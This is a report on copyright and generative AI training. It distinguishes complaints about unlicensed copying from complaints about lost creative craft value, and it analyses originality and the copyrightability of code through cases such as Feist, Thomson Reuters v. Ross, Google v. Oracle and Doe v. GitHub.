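# AI training, copyright and the value of creative craft in code and art

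## Two complaints about AI and creative work

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music, video and computer code on request. Developers train them on very large collections of existing work, much of it under copyright, the law that gives authors control over the copying of what they make. *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (Brauneis, 2024) calls it common knowledge that the developers of most prominent models used copyrighted works without the owners' authorization. At that time, authors and copyright owners had filed about twenty lawsuits over generative AI. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026), a digest from the Copyright Alliance, a US rights-holders' group, reports eight new AI copyright suits in that month.

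Writers, illustrators and programmers who object to these systems make two complaints. The copying complaint is that companies used particular works to build a commercial product without asking or paying. EVOX Productions, for instance, is suing Stability AI, Runway and other companies over about 104,000 photographs of cars, according to *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), an entry on PayAuthors, a website that tracks this litigation. Such cases move slowly. The hearing that could settle much of the first class action by artists against image-generation companies is not scheduled until 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

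The value complaint is that AI systems can now quickly and cheaply do work that once took people years to learn, such as drawing in a certain manner or naming and arranging code so that a colleague can follow it. This complaint is about the loss of craft value, meaning whatever makes skilled creative work worth having or doing, whether or not the law protects it. The blogger suzyahyah, in *Grief of a Craftsman* (2026), writes that the value of being a craftsman in software is shrinking. Programmers developed standards of readable code so that people could work on a program together, and if people stop reading code, the standards lose their purpose. Copeland (2026), in *Why Even Write Code in a Professional Context?*, can find no convincing reason to write code by hand at work, hates that conclusion, and wishes he had retired before the change. Rinaldi (2026), in *The Joy of Programming*,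 describes a gain as well as a loss. He had always had more ideas than he had the time or skill to code, and AI agents made him more creative, but they also made problem-solving, the half of the work he had loved as much, significantly worse.

Many people make both complaints together. The U.S. Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments when it asked for views on AI in 2023, and *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) quotes one from an artist, Bonnie Smith. She wrote that AI tools were "actively threatening my ability to get jobs in my field" and, in the next sentence, that anyone could steal the art she had posted online to build her career. Her first point is about value and her second is about copying, but she presents them as one injury.

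Objectors have reasons beyond anger for combining the complaint about copying with the complaint about lost value. The same companies are responsible for both, and objectors argue that the copying makes the competition possible. The Writers Guild of America told the Copyright Office that fair use, the US defence for some unlicensed copying, would force writers to compete with scripts from systems trained on their own work. The Association of American Publishers compared it to making authors subsidize their competitors. Copyright law also gives people an incentive to present a complaint about value as one about copying, because losing work to a cheaper rival is not by itself grounds for a copyright claim.

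Programmers and artists also differ in which complaint they stress. Lefkowitz (2026), in *Programming Isn't Special*, observes that nearly every creative field is pushing AI away while many experienced programmers use it and think that acceptable. He thinks this is because programmers don't see their work as art, a view he disagrees with. His best-known invention, Deferred, which manages results a program is still waiting for, began as an aesthetic reaction to code that worked but was ugly. Rašić (2026), in *"Code was never the hard part" is an insult to all programmers*, cites both programmers' anger at the copying of their code and their sense of lost identity and purpose as evidence that writing code is hard.

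### Four points where copying can occur

"Training on someone's work" covers several separate acts, and the copying complaint is stronger against some than others. The Copyright Office goes through the acts in order.

Developers scrape websites or download datasets that others have compiled, then move the files between storage systems, convert them to other formats and filter out what they do not want. Each step makes copies, usually of whole works. The Pile, a text dataset used to train a number of language models, includes 196,640 books from an unauthorized source. Most commenters accepted, or at least did not dispute, that copying at this stage falls within a copyright owner's rights. In the Office's view, deleting the files afterwards does not change that.

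The next step is to train the model, which is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The Office illustrates the idea with 2*x* + 5, which has the structure *ax* + *b* and the adjustable numbers 2 and 5. If a training example pairs the input 3 with the output 13, the function's answer of 11 is too low, so the training procedure raises both numbers slightly, perhaps to 2.1 and 5.1, which gives 11.4. As this is repeated over many examples, the function comes to fit them. A modern network has billions of these numbers, called weights, which start out random. For a language model, a typical example is a stretch of text, and the output to match is the next word.

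Training on a work requires loading it, or large parts of it, into the computer's memory in batches. Whether such brief copies count legally depends on how long they last. One US appeals court held that software loaded into memory long enough for a technician to examine it was a copy. Another held that a buffer did not make copies of a television stream when it kept each fragment for no more than 1.2 seconds. This may matter little for AI, since developers will already have made more durable copies.

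The third point is whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on. In the example above, the developer doesn't have to keep the pair 3 and 13 after training, but the change it made to *a* and *b* remains. Google accordingly told the Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI described weights as strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships. Critics answered that models sometimes output training works almost word for word, which is known as memorization, so the works must be in the weights in some form. The Office takes a middle position, that copying a model's weights can infringe only if they retain substantial protected expression from a given work. This matters most for people who had no part in the training, because anyone who downloads a model that contains someone's picture may be copying the picture too.

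Last, copying can occur in the output. Users have obtained near-exact film stills, recognizable cartoon characters and passages of news stories. Some systems also fetch documents from a database or the web while answering a request, so they can copy a document that was never in the training data. But much of the value complaint is about outputs that resemble no particular work and can still do the job for which a client would have paid an illustrator.

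### What copyright protects, and what it leaves free

In the United States, copyright covers original works fixed in a lasting form. *17 U.S.C. §102. Subject matter of copyright* (1990) lists the kinds of work covered, such as writing, pictures, music and film. Computer programs are also eligible. A work is "original" if, roughly, the author made it independently and with a little creativity. Copyright protects a work's expression, meaning the particular words, lines, images or code in which the author put an idea. The same section excludes any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle or discovery. Lawyers call this the idea/expression distinction. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction, also excludes facts, such as the names and addresses in a telephone directory.

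Some people feared that copyright in a program would give the programmer control over methods as well as over the "writing" that expressed them. Congress replied, in an explanation that Digital Law Online reproduces, that copyright covers the programmer's expression but not the processes or methods in the program. This distinction is easier to state than to apply, because the text of a program is also what makes a computer do something.

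A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy the work, distribute it, perform or display it publicly, and make works derived from it, such as translations. A licence is the owner's permission to do one of these things, for a fee or on other conditions. An illustrator might license a drawing only for one book cover. A programmer might publish code under an open-source licence, which lets anyone copy it on stated terms.

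According to the Copyright Office, infringement has two elements: the claimant owns a valid copyright, and the defendant copied original parts of the work. Influence alone is not infringement. Brauneis imagines a journalist who picks up the habit of short, sharp sentences from a Hemingway novel and uses it in a news article. The novel influenced the article, but the article almost certainly does not infringe, because it does not take enough of the novel's protected expression to be substantially similar.

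A defendant who did copy may still plead fair use. The judge weighs four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the defendant used
- the effect on the potential market for the work or on its value

A defendant who claims fair use has to prove it, and learning from a work does not automatically qualify. Brauneis considers a writer who photocopies an entire library novel to study at home and truthfully swears never to write anything like it. He sees no reasonable reading of current law under which that copy is fair use. AI developers argue that their copying is different in kind. Meta told the Copyright Office that the purpose of training is to identify patterns of language across a broad body of text, not to extract anyone's protectable expression. Other companies and investors warned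 that requiring licenses would stifle the technology.

US judges have been ruling since 2025 on whether unlicensed AI training is fair use. In October 2026 the question was still before the court in the combined litigation against OpenAI, where the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief opposing the defendants' request for judgment without a trial. The Alliance argues that robust markets for licensing works to AI developers already exist, so unlicensed training causes a kind of harm that the fourth fair use factor recognizes. That factor covers the effect on a work's market and value, so a copying case can include something close to the value complaint.

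### A function and an illustrator

Two small examples make these distinctions easier to handle. The first is a function, a named piece of a program, that computes the volume of a cylinder:

```
// How much a tin holds, in cubic centimetres
function cylinderVolume(radius, height) {
  const lid = Math.PI * radius * radius;
  return lid * height;
}
```

The programmer who wrote it multiplies the area of the circular lid by the height, which is the school formula *V* = π*r*²*h*. The Copyright Office's *Circular 31* lists mathematical principles, formulas and algorithms among the things copyright does not protect. A model could also pass the exact text to its users, including the comment about the tin and the name "lid". The computer ignores the comment, and replacing "lid" with "x" in both places would not change any result. Duan (2026) argues in *What Is Copyrightable in Software?* that elements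 like these, which only help human readers, are the strongest basis for copyright in code. Yet if a model did output these exact lines, it might be hard to say whose they were, since many programmers must have written something nearly identical.

A model could also learn a programmer's habits. This programmer names an intermediate quantity after a part of a real object, so that the reader can picture it. A model might do the same in a function for cones or boxes without repeating any of the lines above. Also, an employer who once paid for someone able to write clear functions can now get a correct one from a model in seconds.

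The other example is an illustrator who draws crowded streets from above in a broken ink line, leaves the faces blank, and uses only one colour, a rusty orange, for whatever the story is about. Readers recognize her drawings before they find the signature. A developer who collects her published pictures to train a model copies each one whole, whatever the model later produces. The model might then output one of those pictures, or something very close to it. More often, perhaps, it will produce a harbour she never drew, seen from above in broken ink, with blank faces and one orange boat. PayAuthors reports that the image companies in the EVOX case say their outputs copy only a photographic "look". The Copyright Office states that copyright does not protect style as a separate element, but that imitating a style may sometimes capture protected elements of a work. Whether or not the imitation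 is legal, a publisher who wants a cover in her style may no longer need to hire her.

For both of them, the question is whether the two complaints can be separated. If a court or a licensing fee settled the copying complaint, would the complaint about value still stand, and on what grounds? And does the copying complaint depend on the loss of value? Answering requires looking first at originality, because copyright protects only what an author originated, then at where the expression lies in a text like the cylinder function, which is mostly functional, and then at style, which is the illustrator's case. It also requires evidence about what models reproduce and arguments about where the value of creative work lies. The report then asks directly whether the copying claim can be separated from the claim about value, and applies the answer to two current disputes, over what happens to licences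 and credit when AI tools rewrite open-source code, and over who counts as the author of work that a person and an AI system made together.

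## How originality is judged

Copyright lawyers use the word "original" much more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where calling a drawing original praises it as unlike any other or unusually good. The qualities that programmers and artists prize in their own work are often not the ones that make it legally original.

US copyright requires independent creation and a minimum of creativity. Independent creation means that the author made the work without copying it from someone else. Creativity, in the legal sense, means at least a little choice that was not mechanical or inevitable. The work does not have to be novel, meaning unlike anything that existed before, or have artistic merit.

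The US Supreme Court decided the leading case, *Feist v. Rural*, in 1991. Rural, a local telephone company, published a directory that listed its roughly 7,700 customers alphabetically. Feist took several thousand of Rural's entries for a directory of about 47,000 that covered a much larger area. Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, recount that 1,309 of the entries were identical, and that four of the copied listings were fictitious, planted by Rural to catch copyists. There was no real doubt about the copying, but Rural lost because its customers' names, towns and numbers were facts, which it had not created, and listing people by surname was not creative. The Court also rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, under which some lower courts had treated the labour of compiling as a ground for copyright.

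The Court set a very low standard for creativity, and most works meet it. A work need not be novel, because two people who independently produce the same work do not infringe each other's copyright. It also does not have to be good or serious. According to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld the copyright in a full-body banana costume because of its combination of colours, lines, shape and length.

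Under these rules, the illustrator's weakest sketch qualifies for copyright as easily as her best cover. The years she spent learning to draw crowds from above don't help her qualify, since the court in *Feist* rejected labour as a ground for protection. It is less clear whether the cylinder function qualifies. Its author may well have written it without copying, but a judge could doubt that three lines based on a school formula involve even slight creativity.

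### Headnotes and the sculptor

Judges applied this low threshold to AI training material in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database lawyers use to search for court decisions. Anyone may copy the decisions, because US judicial opinions are not copyrightable. Westlaw's editors add headnotes above each opinion, which briefly state its points of law and link to the relevant passages.

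The Third Circuit's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes the editors' precise guidelines. A headnote should convey one of a judicial opinion's most important points, be clear and concise, include only the essential facts, and stay within 800 characters where possible. Editors generally follow the court's language but must add enough context for a reader who has not seen the opinion.

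The trial court sealed the headnotes in dispute, so the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, made up an example for the District of Delaware ruling, based on a sentence in *Feist*. The Supreme Court had written that "original" means only that the author created the work independently, "as opposed to copied from other works", and with at least some minimal degree of creativity. Bibas's example omits the phrase about copying and keeps nearly everything else.

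Ross wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. Thomson Reuters refused its request for a licence because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from a company called LegalEase. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from opinions, which the drafters labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The drafters turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions, although LegalEase had told them not to paste headnotes in directly. Ross's system returned only passages from opinions and generated no text of its own.

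In 2023, Judge Bibas thought that a headnote's originality depended on how far its words overlapped with the opinion, and he left the question to a jury. He changed his mind in February 2025, in the District of Delaware's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. He held that the headnotes are original as a collection because they involve choices of selection and arrangement, which *Feist* accepts as a ground for protecting compilations of facts. He also held that each headnote is copyrightable by itself, comparing the editor to a sculptor. Nobody can copyright a raw block of marble, but a sculptor makes a copyrightable work by choosing what to cut away, and an editor likewise picks a few words out of a long opinion. On this reasoning, even a headnote that quotes the opinion word for word is original.

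Bibas thought all the headnotes were original, but his ruling covered only 2,243 of them because it also required proof of copying. Thomson Reuters had accused Ross of infringing 21,787. Bibas examined 2,830 for which Ross's own expert had reported that the memo questions closely resembled the headnotes, while the headnotes differed significantly from the opinions. He compared the question, headnote and opinion for each one, and for 2,243 he found the copying so obvious that no reasonable jury could deny it. A verbatim headnote could not be among these, because the memo's drafter might have taken the same words from the opinion. So his boldest claim about originality, that even a word-for-word extract qualifies, did not affect the result.

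A Third Circuit panel affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves treated the dispute as an ordinary copyright case and found that the undisputed evidence showed a creative spark in Thomson Reuters's materials. The panel also rejected Ross's fair use defence. Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

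Not everyone accepts the comparison between a headnote editor and a sculptor. William Patry, a copyright scholar, wrote in *Westlaw and AI* (Patry Copyright Blog, 2025) that he had looked at many headnotes and had never thought of Michelangelo. A better reason for doubt is that a sculptor can find any figure in the marble, whereas an editor has to find what the court held. Ross argued on appeal, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025), that an unprotected sentence in an opinion cannot gain protection when an editor isolates it.

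Two careful editors could disagree about which points in a long opinion deserve a headnote, or how much context a stranger to the case needs, and the guidelines leave those decisions to them. They have much less freedom in the wording. Meeker (2025), a copyright licensing lawyer who filed a brief supporting Ross, argues that the better crafted a headnote is, the less expressive it is. If she is right, a headnote can be valuable for its craft without being original, and a clumsy editor who strays from the court's words has a better claim to copyright than a skilled one who writes an exact, brief statement with nothing personal in it.

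### Does a headnote merge with the law it states?

Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not cover the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only one or a few ways, because owning the wording would amount to owning the idea.

Scheffler and colleagues describe two typical cases. In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), the plaintiff had written the text for a sweepstakes promotion and complained that Procter & Gamble had used very similar text. The court accepted that his text contained original authorship and that other wordings were possible, but ruled against him because the subject was so narrow that there was "at best only a limited number" of them. In *Herbert Rosenthal Jewelry v. Kalpakian* (1971), a jeweller claimed the arrangement of stones on a bee-shaped pin but could not say what other arrangement a competitor could use without infringing. The Third Circuit reached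 the opposite result on the banana costume, holding that there are many other ways to make a costume resemble a banana.

Bibas dismissed merger in a sentence or two, saying that there are many ways to express points of law from judicial opinions. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), the Authors Alliance, a US group that supports open access to knowledge, objects that this misunderstands the rule. It argues that anything can be reworded with enough "verbal acrobatics", so a court should count only the reasonable, natural ways of stating a point. It says there are few of these in law, where precise terms matter, and that under Bibas's approach the first person to summarize a ruling succinctly could stop others from doing so. The group repeated the objection after the appeal in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

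The two sides disagree about which alternatives count. *Morrissey* favours the Alliance here, because the court found merger while admitting that other wordings existed. The specimen headnote also supports the Alliance. One could reword it to say that a work is original if its author made it without copying and used a little imagination. That is a fair paraphrase, but a lawyer would hesitate over "imagination", which isn't the Court's word and might suggest a higher standard.

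Some real headnotes became public in 2024, when Thomson Reuters defended them in a court filing. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters redacted reply regarding copyrightability of headnotes* (2024), a post on a blog about AI litigation, sets three of them beside the opinions and counts the words:

| Subject of the headnote | Words from the opinion | Words the editor added |
|---|---|---|
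| How a court treats a plaintiff's evidence of jurisdiction | 45 | 21 |
| When to dismiss a case as a sanction | 28 | 18 |
| Jury instructions on bribery | 37 | 8 |

The counts for the second and third headnotes leave out the legal citations at the end. The first headnote keeps the judge's comparison of the court to a "data collector". In the third, the editor mostly replaced names with "official" and "defendant". Thomson Reuters called its headnotes distillations that involve creative decision-making, and cited cases in which courts had protected used-car valuations and a choice of which baseball cards to call "premium". The blog's author was not persuaded, and it is hard to see how a second editor with the same guidelines could have avoided most of these words. But all three headnotes come from Ross's list of those it considered uncopyrightable, so they may not be typical.

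The objection is weaker against the 2,243 headnotes. Bibas selected those because their wording differs from the opinion's, so each point can be stated in at least two ways, the judge's and the editor's. Anyone can quote the judge for free, so copyright in the editor's version does not stop people from stating the rule. A rival editor who wrote the same sentence without copying would not infringe, although one who had used Westlaw might find that hard to prove. Bibas also accepted that the less protectable expression a work contains, the more similar a copy must be to infringe it.

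Law professor Eric Goldman says in *Some Comments on Today's Thomson Reuters v. Ross Copyright Ruling* that headnotes by independent writers would vary very little. Someone could test this by giving twenty editors the same opinion and the same guidelines. If they wrote nearly identical sentences, the Alliance would have the stronger argument even for the 2,243 headnotes, no matter how many other wordings were possible.

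### Free and creative choices in Europe

In EU law a work is original if it reflects the author's free and creative choices. A choice is free if neither the work's purpose nor an outside rule dictates it. The EU's Court of Justice has developed this test in a series of cases, which Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art* traces from *Infopaq* to *Brompton* and beyond. In *BSA*, a Czech software case, the Court held that there is no originality where an idea can be carried out in so few ways that idea and expression cannot be separated, which makes merger part of the originality test.

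In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the originality test to applied art, meaning useful objects with a designed appearance. According to its *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), the Swedish manufacturer Asplund had accused the retailer Mio of selling dining tables very like its own. In the joined case, the Swiss manufacturer USM was suing the retailer konektra in Germany over furniture. The Court ruled that national courts may not apply stricter requirements to furniture than to other works. According to the law firm Jones Day's *Copyright in Applied Art* (2025), originality is the only requirement, and the author's intentions play only a limited part in proving it.

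Not every admired object qualifies for copyright. The German law firm Grünecker's note *CJEU clarifies rules for copyright protection for works of applied art* (2025) mentions that Germany's Federal Court of Justice denied copyright in Birkenstock sandals, which the firm counts among iconic fashion items.

The ruling differs from the American approach on infringement of works with little originality. According to the summary in IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025), a court must ask whether the later object recognizably reproduces creative elements of the earlier one. It does not matter whether the two make the same overall visual impression or how original the earlier work is. Bibas, by contrast, required closer similarity where there was less to protect. If a European court did find a headnote original, it could not excuse a loose copy because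 that originality was slight, so the decision on whether a work is original at all matters more.

Headnotes might have trouble passing that threshold. An editor who must follow the court's language and keep to 800 characters has little choice of wording, though the choice of which points to include may be free enough. The Court of Justice also held that protection cannot be refused just because someone else could create something similar, so Goldman's argument would need more than the possibility that two editors would write similar headnotes. The illustrator would pass easily, because a picture of a crowded street does not require blank faces or a single patch of orange.

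### Putting a number on it

Phrases such as "creative spark" give a judge little to measure. Computer scientists Scheffler and colleagues propose a number that could help a court decide whether one work is substantially similar to another. It measures, roughly, how much easier the later work is to produce for someone who has the earlier one.

Call the earlier work *x* and the later one *y*. The background, *bg*, is everything that both sides agree is free to use, including facts, ideas and public-domain texts. Now imagine the cheapest computer program that outputs *y* from the background alone, and the cheapest one that outputs *y* from the background together with *x*. The "derivation similarity" is the difference in cost:

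DerSim(*x*, *y* | *bg*) = LK(*y* | *bg*) − LK(*y* | *bg*, *x*)

The LK complexity of a text is the smallest possible sum of the length in bits of a program that produces it and the logarithm of the number of steps that program runs. Counting steps prevents a tiny program from getting a low score by trying every possible text until it hits the right one. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff would submit a program that uses the plaintiff's work *x*, the defendant would submit one that does not, and the court would calculate the difference between the two programs' sums.

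Suppose, for example, that someone copies a headnote exactly, so that *y* is the same as *x*. The opinion is in the public domain and belongs to the background. A program that has the headnote can be very short because it only needs to copy the text, while a program without the headnote has to rebuild it from the opinion.

If the headnote is one sentence quoted verbatim from an opinion of 10,000 words, a program that reproduces it from the opinion needs only the positions where the sentence begins and ends. Picking one position out of 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, so picking both takes about 27. This is one way to measure the editor's choice, like a sculptor's, of what to leave in place. Scheffler and colleagues cite Claude Shannon's estimate that an English word carries about 11.8 bits, so the choice contains slightly more information than two words.

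For the bribery headnote, the program also has to supply the editor's eight added words, which take roughly 94 bits. The 21 words added in the jurisdiction headnote take about 248 bits. Without a source to draw on, the same 66 words would take about 779 bits. These figures are crude and probably too high, since legal phrases are easier to guess than average words.

The same arithmetic makes merger a matter of degree. If a rule has only eight natural wordings and the background lists them all, a program can identify the right one with 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. The similarity score is then about 3, however long the sentence is. With a thousand natural wordings, it would be about 10. Bibas and the Authors Alliance could both accept the formula and still disagree about how many wordings the background should list.

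Scheffler and colleagues apply their measure to *Feist* by putting every phone number, name and address in the state into the background, along with Rural's own entries. Any program must then specify which entries went into Feist's directory, and access to Rural's book makes that no easier, so the score is close to zero. Their results agree with the courts in all the cases they examine, including the jewelled bee. This is weak evidence, though, because they chose the background for each case knowing how it had ended. In *Feist*, they treated nearly all of Rural's directory as free material because the Supreme Court had held that it was.

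That points to the main limit. The measure does not determine which parts of a work are original. The parties or the court must settle that first, and in *Ross* it was the very thing in dispute. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge several other problems:

- No one can compute the cheapest possible program in general, so a court would have to rely on the best programs that the parties can find.
- The score runs from zero up to the full cost of *y*, with no line on it that marks infringement.
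- A party could slip a disguised copy of the work into the background.
- The comparison becomes unreliable when both programs are very long, unless the plaintiff narrows the claim.

Another problem is that the measure rewards unpredictability. A string of random words is hard to reproduce and would score higher than a graceful sentence of the same length, so a high score does not show merit. For computer programs, the main difficulty would again be defining the background, since the parties would first have to agree which lines the program's task made necessary.

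## Where the expression in computer code lies

Before a court can ask which lines of a program its task made necessary, it has to know what sort of choice counts as expression in code at all. Duan traces the long trouble over this question to three propositions that each look true but cannot all be true together:

- Computer code is copyrightable.
- Methods of operation are not copyrightable.
- Computer code is a method of operating a computer.

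Congress was slow to settle whether copyright protects computer programs. In 1965 the Copyright Office was registering programs even though it doubted that they qualified. The Copyright Act of 1976 left the question open, and in 1980 Congress adopted the recommendations of a commission that favoured protection. One commissioner, the novelist John Hersey, dissented because he thought programs aren't written for people to read.

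The rule against owning methods goes back to *Baker v. Selden*, an 1880 Supreme Court case. Charles Selden had published a book explaining a bookkeeping system, with forms that showed transactions and account balances together on a two-page spread. Baker published similar forms. The Court held that Selden's copyright covered his explanation but not the system. Others could therefore copy the forms to use the system, even though Selden's layout was unusual and bookkeepers had several others to choose from. This goes further than merger, which applies only when there are few alternatives. Duan derives a strict test for programs from the case. An element is functional, however creative the choice was, if it affects the program's output, the order in which the computer carries out instructions, or the contents of memory.

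A computer's memory is a long row of numbered slots, and its processor carries out instructions that are also numbers. On one processor, the instruction 128 5 3 4 adds the numbers in slots 3 and 4 and puts the sum in slot 5. If slots 3 and 4 hold someone's wages and interest, slot 5 then holds that person's income. Few people want to write programs this way, so a programmer types `income = wages + interest`, and a program called a compiler translates the line into numbers. The compiler chooses the slots and usually discards the three names.

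### Altai, the Manifesto and Oracle

Some judges avoided the contradiction by treating almost any choice as expression. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), the Third Circuit held that a program's purpose was its idea and that everything not necessary to that purpose was expression. Under this rule, a rival who wrote entirely new code could infringe by organizing it in a similar way.

The Second Circuit rejected that rule in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), where Judge Walker set out a three-step test. A court first describes the program at several levels of abstraction, from single instructions up to its general purpose. At each level, it then filters out what copyright does not cover: ideas, choices dictated by efficiency or outside demands, and material in the public domain. Finally, it compares what remains with the defendant's program. The order of the steps is sensible, but the test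 gives a judge no indication of what to expect after the filtering. Three years later, in *Lotus v. Borland*, the First Circuit called the test misleading and held that a spreadsheet's menu commands were a method of operation. The Supreme Court reviewed that decision and split evenly.

In 1994 Pamela Samuelson, Randall Davis, Mitchell Kapor and J.H. Reichman gave a more radical answer in *A Manifesto Concerning the Legal Protection of Computer Programs*. They wrote that programs "have almost no value to users as texts" and that their value lies in behaviour. They thought this behaviour deserved some legal protection, but not through copyright, which they thought should cover little beyond the literal text. On their account, a competitor can take most of a program's value without copying a line of it. This is close to the value complaint that programmers made about AI three decades later.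 Their claim is only about users, though, and a colleague who has to repair the program next year does value it as a text.

The Supreme Court had another chance to settle the question in *Google v. Oracle*. Google wanted Java programmers to find Android familiar, so it gave Android subroutines (functions, like the one for cylinders) with the same names, groupings and inputs as those in part of Oracle's Java. Google copied about 7,000 lines of declarations, the opening lines that state a subroutine's name and inputs, but not the instructions inside.

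The trial court held in 2012 that the declarations were not copyrightable. The Federal Circuit reversed in 2014, largely because Java's designers had unlimited options when they chose and arranged them. Duan considers that reasoning inconsistent with *Baker*, since Selden had options too. In 2021 the Supreme Court assumed for argument's sake that the declarations were copyrightable, and ruled for Google on fair use. Justice Breyer wrote for the majority that the declarations were further than most programs from the core of copyright. Justice Thomas, in dissent, thought the specific protection for code overrode the general exclusion of methods.

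### Elements that only readers notice

Duan keeps both legal rules and argues that code is more than a method of operation. Much of a program's text has no effect on the computer. He calls part of a program a communicative element if it leaves the output, the order of operations and the contents of memory unchanged, and the programmer intends it to affect human readers.

Names used only inside one block of code are the clearest case. Programmers call them bound variable names. Here is the cylinder function again, with its comment removed and each bound name replaced by a letter:

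```
function cylinderVolume(a, b) {
  const c = Math.PI * a * a;
  return c * b;
}
```

For a tin with a radius of 4 and a height of 10, both versions return about 502.7. But anyone using the new version has to read the arithmetic to find out which number comes first. Guessing wrong and entering 10 and 4 gives about 1,257. The name `Math.PI` has to stay because JavaScript defines it outside the function.

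The name "lid" is communicative, but the decision to calculate the lid's area first and store it is not. A programmer could instead multiply the height by the radius and then by the radius again. The computer would reach the same answer by different steps, and Duan's test counts even that as a functional difference. So the lettered version removes the reference to a lid but keeps the method.

Duan finds several other kinds of communicative element:

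- Comments, which compilers discard.
- Spacing and line breaks, which most languages allow programmers to use freely.
- Equivalent phrasings. In the language C, `x = x + 1` and `x += 1` do the same thing, and Perl lets a programmer write either "if x is not zero" or "unless x is zero".
- The order in which a programmer introduces variables.
- The order of subroutines in a file. Functions for the areas of circles, rectangles and triangles can appear in any sequence in Java. Google's style guide for that language asks only for some logical order that the maintainer could explain.

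He argues that programmers treat these matters as authors would. In 1968 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published a letter attacking the "goto" instruction, which makes a program jump to another place in its text, because he thought readers could not follow how the program had got there. Donald Knuth, another computer scientist, defended some uses of it, and the argument went on for decades. Code written with or without "goto" ends up as jumps in the machine's instructions, so the dispute was mostly about readers.

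The line between communicative and functional choices in code can move. Python offers a compact one-line way to build a list, which was once equivalent to writing out a loop. Recent versions of Python may run the compact form differently to make it faster, so choosing it may no longer be purely communicative. Duan accepts this consequence, reasoning that the improved software now makes use of the difference. One programmer's copyright could therefore shrink because somebody else improved a compiler.

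### What the theory leaves out

Duan excludes anything that helps readers but also affects the computer, such as subroutine names. Suppose one program calls a subroutine named `calculatePi` in a program by a different author. If that author renames it `makePiDigits`, the calling program stops with an error, because the computer looks up subroutines by name in a table in the compiled file. Renaming it in both programs would avoid the error, but Duan answers that they are separate works and a court should judge each alone.

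He also excludes the division of a program into subroutines. Each time the computer enters a subroutine, it has to rearrange memory and jump to a new place, so splitting one block of instructions into five can noticeably slow a program down. Data layouts fail the test for a similar reason. If a medical program stores each patient's name, height and weight in that order, and a programmer swaps the last two, another program that uses the records will read weights as heights.

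These exclusions can look severe, since the effect on the computer may be tiny. Duan defends them because a court that protects a slightly functional element has no obvious place to stop, and would soon return to the Federal Circuit's position in *Oracle*. But deciding where one function should end and the next begin is a large part of what programmers mean by well-organized code, and on this theory a programmer may have a copyright claim to the name "lid" but not to the design of the program that uses it.

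He thinks Oracle sued over the wrong things. It relied on the names and groupings of the subroutines, which other programs depend on, but the declarations had communicative elements, such as the names of their inputs and the order in which they appeared. Google may not have copied even those. Joshua Bloch, one of Java's designers, suspects that Google generated its declarations with a tool that leaves out the input names.

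### Two functions that test for even numbers

In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers are suing over Copilot, a tool that writes code on request. In their complaint, they compare a JavaScript function that Copilot produced with one from Marijn Haverbeke's textbook *Eloquent JavaScript*. Both functions test whether a number is even by subtracting 2 repeatedly until they reach 0, if the number is even, or 1, if it is odd. The usual method is to divide by 2 and check the remainder. If the number is negative, both functions first change its sign.

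| Feature | In the two versions | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for 0, then 1, then a negative number | Same | Functional |
| Repeated subtraction of 2 | Same | Functional |
| The function's name, `isEven` | Same | Functional, since other code may call it |
| The name `n` for the number | Same | Communicative |
| No braces around the returned values | Same | Communicative |
| A test and its result on one line or two | Different | Communicative |

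According to the complaint, Copilot's code differs from the textbook's only in its line breaks, which are meaningless in JavaScript. Duan points out that line breaks mean something to a reader. Copilot's version is tall and indented, and the textbook's is compact. The features that make the two look alike are mostly functional.

The peculiar method is still good evidence that Copilot reproduced something it was trained on, much as the four fictitious listings in *Feist* showed where Feist's entries came from. But proof of copying does not supply protected expression. What remains is a one-letter name, some missing braces and a habit of starting each test on a new line, and it would be surprising if a court found that enough. Anyone worried about even those could write this:

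```
// Take away pairs until nothing or one is left
function isEven(count) {
  return count == 0 ? true
       : count == 1 ? false
       : count < 0  ? isEven(-count)
       :              isEven(count - 2);
}
```

The question marks and colons are JavaScript's short way of writing "if" and "else". This version makes the same tests in the same order and gives the same answers as the textbook's, but its comment, layout, phrasing and variable name are new.

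### How much choice there is in a name

Such a short function is an unfair test, and Duan does not claim that single elements deserve protection. He compares them to musical notes, which mean little alone but can make a melody. He also concedes that copyright may not protect names in general use, because they have acquired a function for people and become "methods of operating a human". In the cylinder function, `radius` and `height` surely belong in this group, and perhaps only "lid" does not. So the theory depends on how often programmers have a choice of names.

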